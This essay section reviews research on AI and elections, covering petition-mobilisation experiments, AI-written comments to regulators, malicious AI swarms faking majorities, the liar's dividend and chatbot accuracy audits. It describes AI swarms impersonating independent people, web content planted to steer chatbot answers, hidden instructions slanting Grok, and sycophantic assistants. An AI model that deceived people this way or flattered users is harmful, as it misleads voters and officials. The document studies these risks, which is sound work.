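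Researchers also see only the operations that somebody catches. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, all of which used its own products. It can't see what someone does with an open model on their own computer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* calls on AI companies to publish regular reports on such operations, as social media companies have learned to do. That would help, but some operations would stay hidden, either because they were very good or because nobody read them, and we don't know which is more common. We can't rely on the operators' own accounts either, because they exaggerate. OpenAI found that the Russians had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with.

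There are two ways to interpret the absence of the predicted catastrophe. Simon, Altay, Kapoor and Narayanan think it didn't happen because the limits on persuasion are real. Kapoor and Narayanan add that such warnings have a poor record. OpenAI held back the language model GPT-2 in 2019 partly because it feared misinformation, and journalists predicted a flood of misinformation when Meta released LLaMA in 2023. In 1912, worries about retouched photographs led to a US bill to ban editing pictures of people without their consent. If people respond to each failed prediction by moving the disaster to the next election, no evidence could count against the prediction.

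The other interpretation is that 2024 was too early to show what AI persuasion could do. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) warn against mistaking the lack of catastrophe that year for stability. Campaigns had little experience with AI, the most persuasive models in the experiments did not exist yet, and the people who made political content still worried about their reputations. At least two of these conditions had changed by 2026. This interpretation also explains why the earlier warnings are a poor guide, since they were mostly about fake articles and pictures rather than chatbots that argue back.

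The evidence favors the first interpretation for content people come across in a feed. Fakes became very common in 2026, but the documented operations still depended on editors, advertising budgets or human employees to reach anyone. Neither side has much evidence about persuasion through chatbot conversations, because few such conversations have taken place outside experiments. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* argues that the alarm before the 2024 election rested on very little evidence. A confident claim that chatbots pose no threat would also rest on very little evidence. Two weeks after the midterms, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that "fundamental questions remain" about how effective the technology is.

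## Which dangers need no large, unwilling audience?

The demand-side argument explains why it is hard to reach millions of people and change their minds, but some uses of AI don't require that. A campaign can use AI to write to a few officials, urge people who already agree with it to act, make an opinion look more popular than it is, or tell voters that a genuine scandal is fake. In each case, at least one of the argument's premises doesn't apply, though the evidence that AI increases the danger is stronger for some of these uses than for others.

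### Getting supporters to act

Mobilisation means getting people to act on opinions they already hold, so it can work even if changing minds is hard. Selective exposure hinders persuasion because partisan websites and chatbots attract people who already agree, but those are the people a campaign needs when it wants signatures, donations or votes.

The best evidence on mobilisation comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, an April 2026 paper by several of the researchers behind the *Levers* experiments. It covers 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part twice. In September 2025 and March 2026, the researchers assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as protecting trees, facial recognition and the voting system. Most participants then talked to an LLM that tried to get them to sign without revealing this aim. The control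 group talked to an LLM about a neutral topic, such as recycling. Conversations lasted about seven minutes.

Participants could then sign the petition on a separate website. They had to give their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

| Effect compared with the control group | September 2025 | March 2026 |
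|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation, not an alternative | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 points | – |
| Clicks on a dull task that earned the organisation 3p each (maximum 100) | +2.3 clicks | – |

The effect on clicking was the weakest, worth about 7p per person, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. Clicking was also the most tedious of these acts, which is a reason to doubt that the effect on signatures would carry over to anything that takes much effort.

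The researchers also measured how much people supported the petitions, and found no sign that the AI versions that changed attitudes most also got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. But eight versions are very few, so the true correlation in the second study could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

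The results for particular strategies are more convincing. Of the eight strategies, giving people facts about the issue changed attitudes the most and raised signing the least, though still by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7. People who said they had learned a lot tended to be in the groups whose attitudes changed most, but not in the groups that signed most. So claim density, the main explanation for AI's effect on opinions, doesn't seem to explain its effect on actions.

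The AI changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but it increased signing mostly among people who already had. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but they checked that the pattern didn't arise simply because supporters had no room left to move on the attitude scale. This pattern suggests that the AI mostly got supporters to do something they already had reason to do.

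That could make mobilisation cheaper than persuasion. Chen and colleagues paid $2.39 to $3.68 to get someone to talk with a chatbot. If each conversation raised the chance of a signature by 19.7 percentage points, an additional signature would cost about $12 to $19, compared with their estimate of $48 to $74 per person persuaded. Most campaigns value a signature less than a changed mind, and this calculation assumes that people recruited through advertisements would respond like paid participants. But a campaign that contacts its own supporters may not need to pay for recruitment.

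A defender of the demand-side view could reply that organisations have always been able to email their supporters. The study doesn't show how much better a chatbot would do than a well-written email, because the control group had a conversation about something else. The researchers reviewed other experiments on petitions and found that the chatbot's effects were comparable to those of canvassing and direct messages, and often larger. But those experiments differed in many other ways, and some took place in the field, where nobody had paid participants for their attention.

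Signing a petition about trees also takes only a minute and carries no risk, so the study is weak evidence about voting and even weaker evidence about joining a violent protest. The petitions came from established organisations such as Save the Children and the Woodland Trust, not from propagandists. The heavy consumers of misinformation whom the demand-side argument describes would not need convincing, but no study has measured whether a chatbot on a conspiracy website they read regularly could get them to harass an official named in a false story. An ethical experiment on this would be hard to design.

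### Writing to the people who decide

A campaign doesn't need a large audience if it can influence the few people who make a decision. Most people can ignore political messages, but a legislator's staff read letters from constituents as part of their job. So the premise that most people see little misinformation is irrelevant to the staff, and the premise that attention is finite applies only once they have more letters than they can read.

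Being able to generate text easily also matters more for letters to politicians than for articles. As Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, politicians have long used letters to judge how much the public cares about an issue, because writing one takes effort. False articles were already plentiful before LLMs, but fake letters that each seemed to come from a different person were not. Letters are no longer good evidence of public concern if anyone can produce 1,000 of them in an afternoon.

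This kind of deception predates LLMs. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public to comment on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. One organised campaign against the rule generated more than 8 million comments, and one student who supported the rule submitted 7 million with an automated script. The deception was easy to spot because only 6 percent of the 21.7 million comments were unique, but an LLM could have made every comment different.

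In 2020, Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators' offices could tell letters written by GPT-3 from letters written by people. Students wrote letters for and against positions on six issues, including gun control, taxes and policing, and the researchers used these to train the model to write more. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, choosing at random whether each legislator received a human or an AI letter, and counted the replies.

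The reply rate was only about 2 percentage points lower for the AI letters. On gun control and health the rates were almost the same, and on education the AI letters did slightly better, though this could be chance. On policing, taxes and reproductive rights, they did about 4 points worse. Some of the AI's mistakes were obvious, as in the letter that began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter."

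GPT-3 is now so old that the experiment is mostly of historical interest, and a current model would be unlikely to make that mistake. The more lasting limitation is that the experiment showed AI letters could pass as letters from constituents, but not that they influenced anyone, since an office can reply to a letter and then ignore it. Each legislator also received only about five emails, so the experiment didn't test what happens when thousands arrive at once.

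A more recent case in California came closer to that. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have discouraged new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency usually gets fewer than ten comments on an item. It received more than 20,000 opposing these rules, sent through CiviClick, a company that advertised itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision.

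The headline goes further than the evidence in two ways. CiviClick's chief executive has since denied that the company used AI in this campaign, according to Takemura in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. It is also unclear how many of the comments were fake. The agency contacted 172 of the people named on them, but only five replied. Two said they had written their comments, and three said they knew nothing about them. People whose names had been misused may have been more likely to reply, so we can't conclude that three fifths of the comments were fake. There were other warning signs, such as an email thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his staff had written.

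The board faced other pressure besides the comments. A federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and the consultant who ran the campaign says nearly 40 local governments opposed the rules. He also told a trade magazine that the emails had made "a massive difference", but the article was sponsored and he had an obvious interest in taking credit.

Even so, the case shows why small audiences deserve attention. The chatbot that texted voters in Wisconsin would have needed to change thousands of votes to affect even a fairly close statewide race, whereas changing two of the seven votes against the rules would have reversed the result. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 deaths.

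Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. Takemura reports that two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people said they had not sent comments that carried their names. It isn't known whether AI wrote any of these messages. The fraud doesn't require AI, because a campaign willing to use people's names without permission can send the same form letter under every name. AI does make the letters harder to recognise as part of a campaign.

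California responded with *SB 1159* (GovBuddy, 2026), signed on 30 September 2026, which bans anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has written to a government agency. The bill's author gave the air-quality comments as the reason for it, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. People may still use AI to write their own comments, as long as they don't send many more than a person ordinarily would. If CiviClick's denial is true, the ban would not have applied to the campaign that prompted it. Requiring agencies to confirm who sent a comment would cover fake letters however they were written, but it would also make it harder for real people to comment.

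Kreps and Kriner suggest that officials learn what the public thinks from polls and town meetings, which are harder to flood with text. If legislators rely on those instead of letters, AI letters will lose much of their influence, but so will honest ones. A small agency is also unlikely to commission a poll on a subject as narrow as water heaters.

Editors can be deceived much as officials can. Iranian operators, for example, placed articles under false names. For both groups, the main gap in the evidence is what happens after a message passes as genuine. An experiment could send some officials AI-written arguments about an upcoming decision, send others nothing, and compare their votes. Without such an experiment, we know that AI can get a letter read but not how often the letter affects a decision. Many legislators have firm positions and a party to answer to, so they may well be hard to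 persuade.

### Making an opinion look popular

Thousands of emails can influence an official even if none contains a good argument, because the official takes them as a sign that the public has made up its mind. A group of fake accounts could influence the public in the same way, by making a minority view look like a majority one. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that people often adjust their opinions more to what they think others believe than to evidence.

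They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adjust to people's reactions, work across platforms, and need little human supervision. Older botnets mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule, which made them easier to detect. Each account in a swarm could have its own slang, interests and posting habits. One might complain about rent for months before mentioning an election. Others could join its discussions, like its posts and appear to reach the same conclusion independently.

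A simple example shows how few accounts this might take. Suppose 100 people comment in a local forum and 30 of them support a proposal. If an operator adds F accounts that all support it, the share of commenters who appear to support it is:

apparent support = (30 + F) / (100 + F)

With 60 fake accounts, support appears to be 56 percent (90 out of 160), although nobody has changed their mind. Just over 40 fake accounts would be enough for a majority. In a discussion with a million commenters, the operator would need more than 400,000. Faking agreement is therefore much easier in a small community, or on a subject that few people discuss, than in a national debate.

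The premise that false content is already plentiful doesn't count against this threat, because the operator needs many people who seem to agree independently. The premise about finite attention applies only partly, because a comment appears below something readers have already chosen to read, while a new article has to compete for them. Most readers never comment, so a few dozen accounts could influence what thousands of silent readers believe about their neighbours.

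The mechanism also depends on readers mistaking one source for many. Ten people who independently report that a bridge is unsafe are much better evidence than one person who reports it ten times. Even a reasonable reader who can't tell that ten accounts have the same operator will give them too much weight.

There is much less evidence that any of this happens. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms recommend content and whom they moderate. Researchers found no measurable effect on opinions from an earlier campaign, the Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the cost and slowness of human operators limited that campaign, and that AI can help remove those limits. But most of its exposure was among committed Republicans, and faster writing alone would not have given the accounts a wider following.

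The October 2026 paper *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, concludes that there is "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It focuses on Africa and has the same first author as the earlier paper, so this is not the verdict of a sceptic. It describes four levels of AI use, which help to show how far known operations are from a swarm:

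| Level | What the AI does | Evidence of real use |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates or varies messages for human operators | Well documented, for example at DCWeekly |
| Coordinated personas | Helps maintain many distinct identities, mostly under human direction | Some documented cases, such as the invented Iranian journalists |
| Adaptive campaign | Agents change messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision | Mostly experimental |
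| Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change the campaign's intermediate goals | Speculative |

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect operations that combine people and AI to come before autonomous swarms. A local activist or influencer already has followers and knows which references will sound natural, while the AI can supply translations and many variations on a message. If this forecast is right, it may be a mistake to wait for evidence about fully automatic systems. A campaign in which 50 real people post AI-written messages could fake agreement just as well as an autonomous swarm, and platforms would find it harder to remove.

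The lack of evidence is also hard to interpret, because a swarm that worked as intended would look like ordinary people talking. The University of Zurich's Reddit accounts showed that AI comments can go unnoticed for months, at least on one forum. But those accounts argued with individuals and did not pretend to agree with one another, so the experiment doesn't help estimate the effect of a faked majority.

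Platforms limit this threat even when text is cheap to generate. They look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. Operators can vary the accounts' behaviour to avoid detection, but they still need to open thousands of accounts, give them plausible histories and stop platforms from linking them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues recommend detection to make swarms more expensive and more likely to be caught, though they don't expect it to stop every swarm.

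Platforms have mixed motives, however. Fake accounts can raise the activity figures that help sell advertising, so a company may not look for them very hard. But if users come to think they are mostly talking to machines, many will leave, which gives the company a strong reason to act. According to the paper, companies are likely to keep fakes at a tolerable level rather than try to eliminate them. Users may also start to ignore strangers and pay attention only to celebrities, verified accounts and established news outlets. That would protect them from fake crowds but make it harder for ordinary people to be heard.

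Limited internet access restricts the threat in some countries too. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues report that 36 percent of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 percent worldwide, and that radio was still the most widely used source of news in a survey of 38 African countries. Language models are also worse at most African languages than at English, which makes fake accounts less convincing but also makes automated moderation less effective.

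But many journalists, civil servants and politicians are online. If they treat social media as a measure of public opinion, a fake majority could influence a radio programme or a government decision without reaching most of the population. This may be the most plausible way for a swarm to matter, because only a few people have to misjudge public opinion.

An operator could also use a swarm against one person. Thousands of accounts could send a journalist or an election official abuse that seems to come from an angry public, with each message written for that target and adjusted to their replies. The premises about exposure and persuasion don't reduce this danger, because the target can hardly avoid seeing the messages and the operator succeeds if the target gives up a job or stops speaking in public. Organised harassment existed long before LLMs, but it used to need many people with free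 time.

Neither swarm paper includes an experiment that measures the central effect. Researchers could build a realistic forum, vary the number of AI accounts that support a proposal, and ask participants what they believe and what they think others believe. That would at least show how large a fake majority has to be before it changes anyone's mind, and whether a warning about fake accounts makes people ignore the majority.

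### Calling real evidence fake

Almost none of the demand-side premises apply to the liar's dividend, the benefit politicians gain by dismissing true information as fake. The politician already has an audience, which has often heard about the scandal. Many listeners would like an excuse to disbelieve it, and the only false content the politician has to produce is the denial.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested how well this works in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about a real scandal involving one of four politicians who were no longer active, though in two of the experiments some watched a video of it instead. The researchers then showed some participants an invented response in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version stressed that it is hard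 to know what to believe these days, while another blamed political opponents and urged supporters to stand by the politician.

When people read about a scandal, both versions raised support for the politician compared with no response, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations respectively across the experiments. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw a claim that the story was fake. Blaming opponents worked best on members of the politician's own party, but it also had some effect on members of the other party.

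Video was much harder to dismiss. In three of four tests, calling it a deepfake had no clear effect. The exception came in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then, 8 percent of people had not heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent in early 2021. But that experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feelings may have been stronger, and it recruited people through a different survey company. Schiff and colleagues can't say which of these made the difference.

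They had expected such claims to reduce trust in the media generally, but found no sign of this. They also found only mixed evidence that people believed the scandal less. Some participants may have known that the story was true and welcomed a reason to keep supporting the politician. A fact-check could remove the gain in support, which suggests that the claim did make others doubt the story.

As Simon, Altay and Mercier pointed out, politicians were already calling damaging evidence fake before generative AI. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed pictures of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos", and an American mayor, Jim Fouts, called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were real. In the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, the effect was also largest for written reports, which people could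 fabricate long before AI. Calling a story fake was at least as effective as simply denying it, but the experiments did not show that it was reliably better. Some of the "dividend" may therefore come from denying a scandal, whether or not the politician calls the story fake.

Cheaper fakes could still make such denials more believable, and this effect of supply doesn't depend on anyone seeing the fakes. After the 2026 midterms, most Americans almost certainly knew how easy realistic videos are to make. False accusations of AI fakery have already done harm in Sudan. In Gabon, a rumour that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped to provoke a failed military coup, though only a small number of soldiers had to take the rumour seriously.

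The experiments are now too old to show how much difference AI has made. They ended in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people could make a convincing fake video. Voters mostly believed video over a politician's denial, but this most reassuring result is the one that better fakes are most likely to have weakened. Researchers could repeat the video experiment with the same scandals and responses to test whether calling a video fake now works as well as calling an article fake. If it does, voters have lost the kind of evidence that politicians found hardest to deny.

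## What if people bring their questions to the AI themselves?

A voter who can't tell whether a video of a politician is genuine can ask a chatbot. Campaigns have had to text about 100 people to get one talking to an AI, but this voter has started the conversation and wants to hear the answer. The demand-side premises about exposure explain why people see little misinformation they didn't look for. They don't cover someone who asks an honest question and gets a false or slanted answer, because that person wanted accurate information.

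Selective exposure doesn't limit AI persuasion much either. People can avoid a newspaper whose politics they dislike, but many presumably choose an assistant because it is good with recipes or spreadsheets, and then ask it about politics too.

### How many people ask

Most American adults still don't get news from chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 15 percent said they did so at least sometimes, up from 9 percent a year earlier. But 65 percent said they never did, and only 1 percent preferred chatbots to other news sources.

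Even fewer adults, 8 percent, said they were using chatbots for information about the midterms in a second Pew survey three weeks before the vote (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). That is still roughly 20 million people, about 2,000 times as many as replied to the campaign chatbot in Wisconsin. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1, reports that 71 percent of these users checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40 percent wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. So about 3 percent of all adults asked an AI for help in choosing a candidate.

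People ask chatbots about politics in general more often than about elections. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, about 56 percent said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so a large minority did. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined public collections of conversations with AI and found that 64.7 percent of users' 248,935 political messages asked for information or an explanation.

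Use of chatbots for news is also growing outside the United States. The Reuters Institute's annual survey of 48 countries and territories found that weekly use rose from 7 to 10 percent in a year, according to the University of Oxford. Press Gazette notes that the same survey found no rise in the US or the UK, which seems to conflict with Pew's results. The Reuters Institute asked about the past week and Pew asked how often people get news from chatbots, so both could be right if more Americans are using them for news occasionally.

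Far more people read AI answers without choosing to use a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77 percent of American adults said they saw AI summaries at least sometimes when they used a search engine, and 59 percent said they saw them often. Most of those summaries are presumably about things like opening hours, but someone who searches for a candidate's name may get one too.

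People who get news from chatbots have some doubts about its accuracy. Of the Americans who ever do so, 57 percent told Pew they saw inaccurate information at least sometimes. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44 percent of active users in the Reuters Institute's survey trusted AI-generated news, but only 4 percent regularly clicked through to the original sources. Users can notice errors they already know enough to recognise, but few check the rest.

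### A fake video and the tools that repeated it

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a named man, supposedly a former student, accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported the next day that the real man of that name said he was not the person in the video.

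Jessica Brandt, who used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes what happened next in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. More than 850,000 people viewed the video within a day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. Independent researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a group tied to Russia that has often made fake whistleblower videos. The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Google's search summary and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. The search summary cited pages that didn't mention the subject.

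Brandt argues that chatbots gave the claim the authority of an answer and could help it reach a much broader audience than a social media post. The added authority is plausible, but nobody has published how many people asked. Most who asked had probably already heard the claim, so the chatbots may have done more to confirm it than to spread it. Confirming it still does harm, because it misleads people who are trying to find out whether it is true. Aslett and colleagues found the same problem in experiments with ordinary searches that returned low-quality sources.

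Brandt blames a data void, because the accusation was less than a day old. She also says it isn't clear that Storm-1516 meant to influence chatbots, which may simply have found the video's claims on the web.

### Writing for the chatbots

Other operators may be trying to influence chatbots. The Pravda network is a group of nearly 300 websites that pose as news outlets and spread pro-Russian claims. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33 percent of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard argued that the network was "grooming" LLMs, which means flooding the web with falsehoods so that they end up in chatbots' training data or search results.

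*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this. In April 2025, researchers put 13 questions based on Russian disinformation to four chatbots, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, but only four of these used it to support a falsehood. Nearly all the citations followed narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. If flooding worked, the researchers argue, Pravda sites would turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, for not publishing all of them, and for counting some answers that had identified the claims as disinformation.

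The two explanations are compatible, though. A network can create falsehoods about subjects that nobody else covers, and chatbots will find them whether or not anyone planned it. For example, the news site Decode39 describes a claim that 450 Ukrainians die every month trying to cross the Tisza River to avoid the draft. According to NewsGuard, the claim came from a Russian influence operation, and 11 Pravda sites amplified it. Reporters are unlikely to have rebutted such a specific number before the claim appeared.

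The audit is better evidence against the idea that volume alone overwhelms chatbots. A thousand more false articles about a well-covered subject seem to add little, much as saturation predicts for human readers, but a few about a neglected subject may be enough to change their answers. The supply of reliable content therefore matters. Morgan Wack, who led the study of DCWeekly, has found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). He and other researchers also found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers if they are in its training data.

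### How often chatbots get it wrong

Audits of chatbots have found very different failure rates. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) is the most detailed one on American elections. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni put 2,400 questions about voting in ten states to six models, half in English and half in Spanish. Most were ordinary, such as how to register, but a quarter were leading questions based on false or misleading claims. Greenwood (2026) gives the overall results for the leading questions in *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed*.

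States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voter questions in late 2025 and again in early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a harsher audit by Forum AI. NPR worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. NewsGuard's *Reports* gives the result of its own earlier audit.

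| Audit | What the auditors asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues | False or misleading election claims | 91% of English answers refuted the claim, about 1% supported it |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | How to vote | 29% of English answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong |
| States United Democracy Center | How to vote | No factual errors, down from 8.2% (ChatGPT) and 6.9% (Google) |
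| NPR | False stories from three governments | Chatbots debunked about three quarters |
| NewsGuard | False claims about controversial news | 11 AI tools repeated more than 28% |
| Bloomberg Government, on Forum AI | Elections | Nearly 36% of answers had a factual error, 90% had some flaw |

The figures differ mostly because the auditors counted different things. Forum AI's 90 percent includes answers that had a clear partisan lean or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet, as one of its own experts explains in Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, so it doesn't mean that nine in ten answers were false.

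De la Fuente and colleagues faulted 29 percent of the English answers, but more than half of those had the basic facts right and left out something a voter might need. About 12 percent of all the English answers were outdated or wrong. Meta's model, for instance, twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The auditors chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the error rate is probably lower elsewhere. The models did worse in Spanish, with 55 percent of answers complete and accurate, compared with 71 percent in English.

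A wrong deadline can keep someone from voting, but it isn't persuasion. Scattered mistakes about deadlines have no common direction, so they are unlikely to help one party much. The answers to leading questions are more relevant to persuasion, and they are reassuring. The auditors asked roughly 300 leading questions in English, and only a handful of answers supported the false claim.

However, they asked each question only once, with no earlier conversation, and accessed five of the six models through developer software instead of the apps voters use. They warn that a real user might argue back and gradually shift the model's position.

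*Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) audited seven chat systems in November 2024 by having a "casually curious" user ask about nine conspiracy theories, with questions such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" The safeguards differed markedly between chatbots and between theories. They seemed strongest for racist theories and theories about national traumas such as 9/11, which suggests that companies had worked on the subjects most likely to embarrass them. Developers have since replaced these models, so the audit is a poor guide to what a user would see today.

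Unlike the other tests, NPR's compared AI tools with search engines. It counted how often a search engine's first page offered only false information among its relevant links, and how often AI tools failed to challenge the false story properly. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries at the top of search results, which are what most people see, failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Microsoft's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that hardly anyone asks such questions. That is a fair point about how often the failures happen, but a much weaker one on the morning after a fake video has reached 850,000 people.

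### What the maker or a government decides

Whoever controls an assistant can influence its answers on any subject, while a planted story can mislead only people who ask about it. The clearest cases so far involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok had hidden instructions to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI reversed both changes and said that nobody had approved them.

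Users caught these changes quickly because they were clumsy. A company that wanted to help a candidate could do it more quietly, for instance by having its assistant mention one side's best argument first. Companies disclose little about how they train their models or choose sources, so outsiders would have to infer such a slant from the answers. OpenAI says it monitors ChatGPT for political bias, but others can't easily check that claim.

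Governments can also require chatbots to slant their answers, one of the exceptions Nyhan and colleagues made to their forecast. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek has refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order limited federal agencies to buying LLMs that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, which gives officials some say over what counts as neutral.

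A government can also influence models it doesn't regulate, as in the audit that found GPT-5.5's answers reflected state control of the press. NPR describes a study in *Nature* that similarly found models gave more positive answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English.

Experiments show that a slanted assistant can change opinions, at least briefly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested phrases favouring one side, which influenced what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues had Americans discuss little-known political issues with a chatbot and then use one to divide an imaginary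 city's budget. People who got a liberal or conservative chatbot moved towards its side, even if they belonged to the opposing party.

Both studies resemble ordinary use more closely than a debate does, because people were using the AI to complete a task. But both measured opinions immediately afterwards, and Fisher and colleagues chose issues on which few people had a settled view. Kalla's eight-week study is better evidence of how a hidden slant affects people over time, and it found very little effect. A slanted assistant can promote a political view only when politics comes up, which for most people isn't very often.

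### When the assistant takes the user's side

An assistant can also mislead people by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. This fits the demand-side view better than the other two routes, because the slant comes from the user. Someone who wanted support for a belief used to have to find an article that roughly matched it. An LLM can write a defence of that exact belief and answer the person's remaining doubts.

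NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It told him it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Johnson called it "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select information that supports the way someone is already leaning and leave them more confident without having learned much.

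The best-known evidence on sycophancy concerns personal advice, not politics. In a study in *Science*, chatbots affirmed what users had done 49 percent more often than people did. Participants who discussed a real personal conflict with a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right, and less willing to apologise, than those who talked to a less agreeable one. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin points out that the humans in the first comparison were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. In one of the experiments, the researchers told the less agreeable AI to treat the user as being in the wrong. A sympathetic friend might have agreed as readily as the sycophantic AI.

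The audits suggest that most assistants don't simply agree when a user states a falsehood about elections. But they may still follow the user's lead on what to emphasise. If someone asks for the best case against a new tax, an assistant can do what they want by giving only that case, and every sentence may be true. In the Verasight survey, about 8 percent of adults said they had used a chatbot to gather information to win an argument.

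This could make people's existing beliefs firmer and better defended without changing which side they are on. A study that counts converts would not detect that effect, but it might matter a great deal later, when someone else tries to change their minds. There is little direct evidence that it happens. Researchers could test it by giving one group a sycophantic assistant and another group a franker one for several months, then comparing how well each group responds to a correction.

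### Compared with what?

Tappin's point about sycophancy is part of a more general argument that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what the person would have done otherwise. A study that compares using a chatbot with using no source at all therefore can't show whether chatbots make the public better or worse informed. The right comparison is with whatever chatbots replace, which might be a search engine, a newspaper, an opinionated relative or nothing.

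He describes experiments in which people researched crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, searched the internet themselves, or did no research. The chatbot and search groups both ended up with more accurate beliefs than the group that did no research, with no detectable difference between the two. A later British study found the same with more topics and newer chatbots. Chatbots did as well as or better than material written by scientific organisations in some studies and worse in others. In another experiment, fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT helped people less than fact-checks designed by human researchers.

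NPR's comparison with search engines supports the same conclusion for chatbots, but not for AI summaries. An audit that finds errors in 12 percent of answers therefore does not by itself show harm. If voters would otherwise have found outdated advice on Facebook, a chatbot may have improved their chances of voting successfully.

The argument is strong against claims about average accuracy, but a slant can do harm even if the average answer improves. People who search for themselves read different pages, whose mistakes and biases partly cancel out. Millions of people who ask the same assistant may get the same slant. And if chatbots take enough readers from newspapers, as Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet fear, what people would otherwise have read gets worse, so the chatbot looks better by comparison even though everyone is less informed than before.

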